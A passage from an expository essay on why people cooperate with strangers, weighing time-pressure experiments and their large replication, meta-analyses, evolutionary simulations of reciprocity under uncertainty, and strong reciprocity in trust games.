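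Participants in the Harvard experiment took a short test of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. The repeated games strongly affected the 65 people who got at least one puzzle wrong and had no significant effect on the 31 who got them all right. This fits the hypothesis, but 31 people split between two groups are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

The better-known evidence comes from experiments with time limits. In 2012, Rand, Greene and Nowak reported that people contributed more to a public good when they had to decide within ten seconds than when they had to wait at least ten. Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated one of these experiments in 21 laboratories with 3,596 participants, fixing the method and analysis in advance. Each participant had $4 or a similar amount in local currency and could contribute any part of it to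 a pot that the experimenters doubled and split among four people.

| Difference in contributions, time pressure minus delay | Original experiment | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | +8.6 points | −0.4 points |
| Only people who kept to the time limit | +15.3 points | +10.4 points |

The effect of time pressure seems to depend on which participants the analysis includes. In the replication, 66% of the people under time pressure missed the deadline, while only 8% of those told to wait answered too early. Excluding everyone who broke the rules removes most of the slow people from the first group and few people from the second. Quick deciders tend to give more even without a time limit, so the remaining groups would differ even if the time limit had no effect. Comparing all participants avoids this problem and shows no effect.

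The deadline sped up even the people who ignored it. In 20 of the 21 laboratories, people under time pressure took between 11 and 16 seconds on average, and those in the other group took between 22 and 34. A supporter of the hypothesis could still argue that the deadline can't have had much effect on people who ignored it, but if halving the time for thought had a sizable effect on generosity, some of it should have been visible.

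The hypothesis also implies that the effect should be strongest in newcomers, who should still have their everyday habits. *Reflection does not undermine self-interested prosociality* argues that people who have often taken part in one-shot games have had a chance to adjust their intuitions. But when Bouwmeester and colleagues looked only at the 2,000 participants who had never taken part in anything similar, those under time pressure gave 2 points less than the others.

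Larger collections of experiments give mixed results. *Cooperation, Fast and Slow* (Rand, 2016), an analysis of 67 studies, supported the hypothesis, although Bouwmeester and colleagues report that its estimate for time pressure was only 1.3 points when it included all participants. *Intuition, Deliberation, and Cooperation* (Rand, 2019) extended the work to 91 experiments. Much of the average effect in this literature comes from six experiments that told participants to rely on emotion over reason. Without them, the effect is about one percentage point and not statistically significant. Telling people to follow their emotions may hint that the experimenter expects generosity, so those six experiments are weak evidence about habits.

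*Altruism, fast and slow?* covers 22 studies with more than 12,000 people and reports that promoting intuition had an effect on giving very close to zero, so the claim that people are generous by reflex has little support. This weakens the social heuristics hypothesis more than the general idea that people act on habits, because someone can think for thirty seconds and still follow a habit if nothing prompts them to question it.

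### When it is unclear whether two people will meet again

Habits can also be inherited. Delton, Krasnow and colleagues argue in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity* (2011) that natural selection would make people generous even to those they don't expect to see again.

Their argument starts from the fact that nobody can be certain a meeting is the only one. Our ancestors lived in small groups and traveled on foot, so they had a fair chance of meeting a stranger again. A person who is unsure can make the mistake of cooperating in a meeting that turns out to be the only one, or of defecting against someone they will meet many more times. Better judgment reduces both mistakes, but for a given quality of judgment, a person can make one less often only by making the other more often.

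Mistaking a lasting relationship for a one-shot meeting can lose a player far more than the reverse mistake. Suppose a player who cooperates gives up 1 and the other player receives 3, and a lasting relationship has ten rounds. Cooperating in a one-shot meeting loses 1. In a lasting relationship, defecting against a willing partner earns 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards, while cooperating would have earned 2 in each of the ten rounds, so this mistake loses 17. Cooperating therefore earns more on average whenever the chance of a lasting relationship is above 1 in 18, or about 6%. The chance must be a little higher if the partner may defect anyway.

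Delton and colleagues tested this with simulated agents in generations of 500, pairing them and giving each one an imperfect clue about whether the meeting was one-shot. In one set of simulations, agents drew the best possible conclusion from the clue, and the trait that evolved was how often they cooperated when they concluded that they would not meet again. The first generation almost never cooperated in that case. Agents who earned more had more offspring, and the process ran for 10,000 generations.

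With the payoffs above and half of all meetings one-shot, agents who thought a meeting was one-shot were wrong 16% of the time. They evolved to cooperate in 87% of the meetings they thought were one-shot when lasting relationships averaged five rounds, and in 96% when they averaged ten. When clearer clues cut the chance of being wrong to 7%, agents still cooperated in 47% of these meetings if relationships averaged ten rounds.

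In another set of simulations, agents always acted on their beliefs, but the amount of evidence they needed to believe a meeting was one-shot could evolve. They evolved to need strong evidence, so they cooperated in about 60% of the meetings that really were one-shot and defected in only 1% of the repeated ones.

The same arithmetic applies to trustees. In Bohnet and Huck's game, a trustee gives up 50 cents by repaying, but earns 30 cents more in each later round of trust and repayment than in a round without trust. If betrayal would end a relationship with ten more rounds left, repaying earns more on average whenever the chance that the two will meet again is above one in six.

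The simulations show only that generosity toward strangers could have evolved this way. The agents could either always defect or play tit-for-tat, and the result depends on relationships being common and valuable. Delton and colleagues checked that the result holds when agents sometimes defect by accident.

A bigger difficulty here is that the simulated agents don't learn during their lives. They stop cooperating with a partner who defects, but this doesn't change how they treat the next partner. Taken literally, the model predicts as much generosity in the twentieth round as in the first, as long as partners keep changing. To explain the decline, it needs an extra assumption, for example that people treat a run of one-off meetings as evidence that the next will be one-off too. This is a natural extension, since Delton and colleagues think cues in the laboratory can compete with what the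 experimenter says, but they didn't model it.

### A real preference for reciprocity

Other researchers think people's kindness to strangers can be explained without habits from repeated dealings. They call it strong reciprocity, which Isler, Gächter and colleagues (2021) define in *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions* as a preference for conditional cooperation in one-shot dilemmas. On this view, a trustee who repays a stranger knows that keeping the money would earn them more, but prefers to repay a person who trusted them.

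Definitions of strong reciprocity vary, which makes the dispute harder to follow. *The Effects of Extra-Somatic Weapons on the Evolution of Human Cooperation* describes it as a tendency to cooperate unconditionally, without present or future reward. People with that tendency would give steadily in every round, so only the conditional version could explain the decline.

In Bolton and colleagues' experiment, buyers with a fixed partner bought more in the first round than buyers who met only strangers. People who carried over a habit from daily life without adjusting it would have behaved the same in both markets. The habit explanation still fits this result if people adjust only partway, as Delton and colleagues' agents do when they cooperate less after clues that a meeting is one-shot. But that version needs an estimate of how far people adjust, and nobody has a good independent measure of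 that.

The evidence on quick decisions also fits a real preference more easily, since someone who wants to repay kindness has no reason to stop wanting to after ten seconds. Some researchers go further and think that people's first impulse is selfish and that cooperating takes self-control. Isler and colleagues tried to reconcile this account with the social heuristics hypothesis and with strong reciprocity, and the title of their paper describes social heuristics as "weak". The earlier *Is intuition really cooperative?* had reported that improved tests support the hypothesis, so even careful experimenters haven't settled the question.

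Supporters of strong reciprocity have to explain how people evolved a preference that leaves them worse off. Their proposals include competition between groups, in which groups of cooperators outlast others, and the joint evolution of genes and culture. Delton and colleagues object that these accounts either conflict with known selection pressures or depend on many untested assumptions. But they also suggest that evolution may have prepared people for possible future meetings by making them generous even when they see nothing to gain. In that case, a trustee's wish to repay a stranger would be sincere, and the two sides would disagree only about where it came from. Trust games can't settle that question, because both sides predict the same repayment.

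The views differ more in what they predict for a game with new partners every round:

| View | First round | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Habits from daily life | Trustors trust and trustees repay, especially where daily life rewards it | Both drop the habit as it fails to pay |
| Evolved bet on meeting again | Trustors trust and trustees repay, even if they believe they won't meet again | No decline unless people learn that such meetings really are one-shot |
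| Strong reciprocity | Trustors trust if they expect repayment, and trustees repay because someone trusted them | Trustors trust less if strangers disappoint them, and trustees who are trusted keep repaying |

Trustees' behavior distinguishes the habit view from strong reciprocity better than trustors' behavior does. Trustors who lose money on strangers would trust less under either view. Trustees, however, earn more by keeping the money in every round, so if repayment were only a habit, they should lose it at least as fast as trustors lose the habit of trusting. In Bohnet and Huck's results, mainly trustors seemed to change, which favors a preference for reciprocity. In Bolton and colleagues' strangers market, sellers became less honest, which fits the habit view better.

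The habit view also doesn't easily explain the restart effect, since players shouldn't suddenly regain a habit they have dropped. It better explains why Kuwabara's trustors kept trusting at a steady level while every agent did good work, because people have no reason to drop a habit that keeps rewarding them. Strong reciprocity predicts the same result. An experiment could separate the two explanations by paying trustors well for trusting strangers who plainly had no choice but to repay, and checking whether trust stayed as high as it does among strangers who repay freely.
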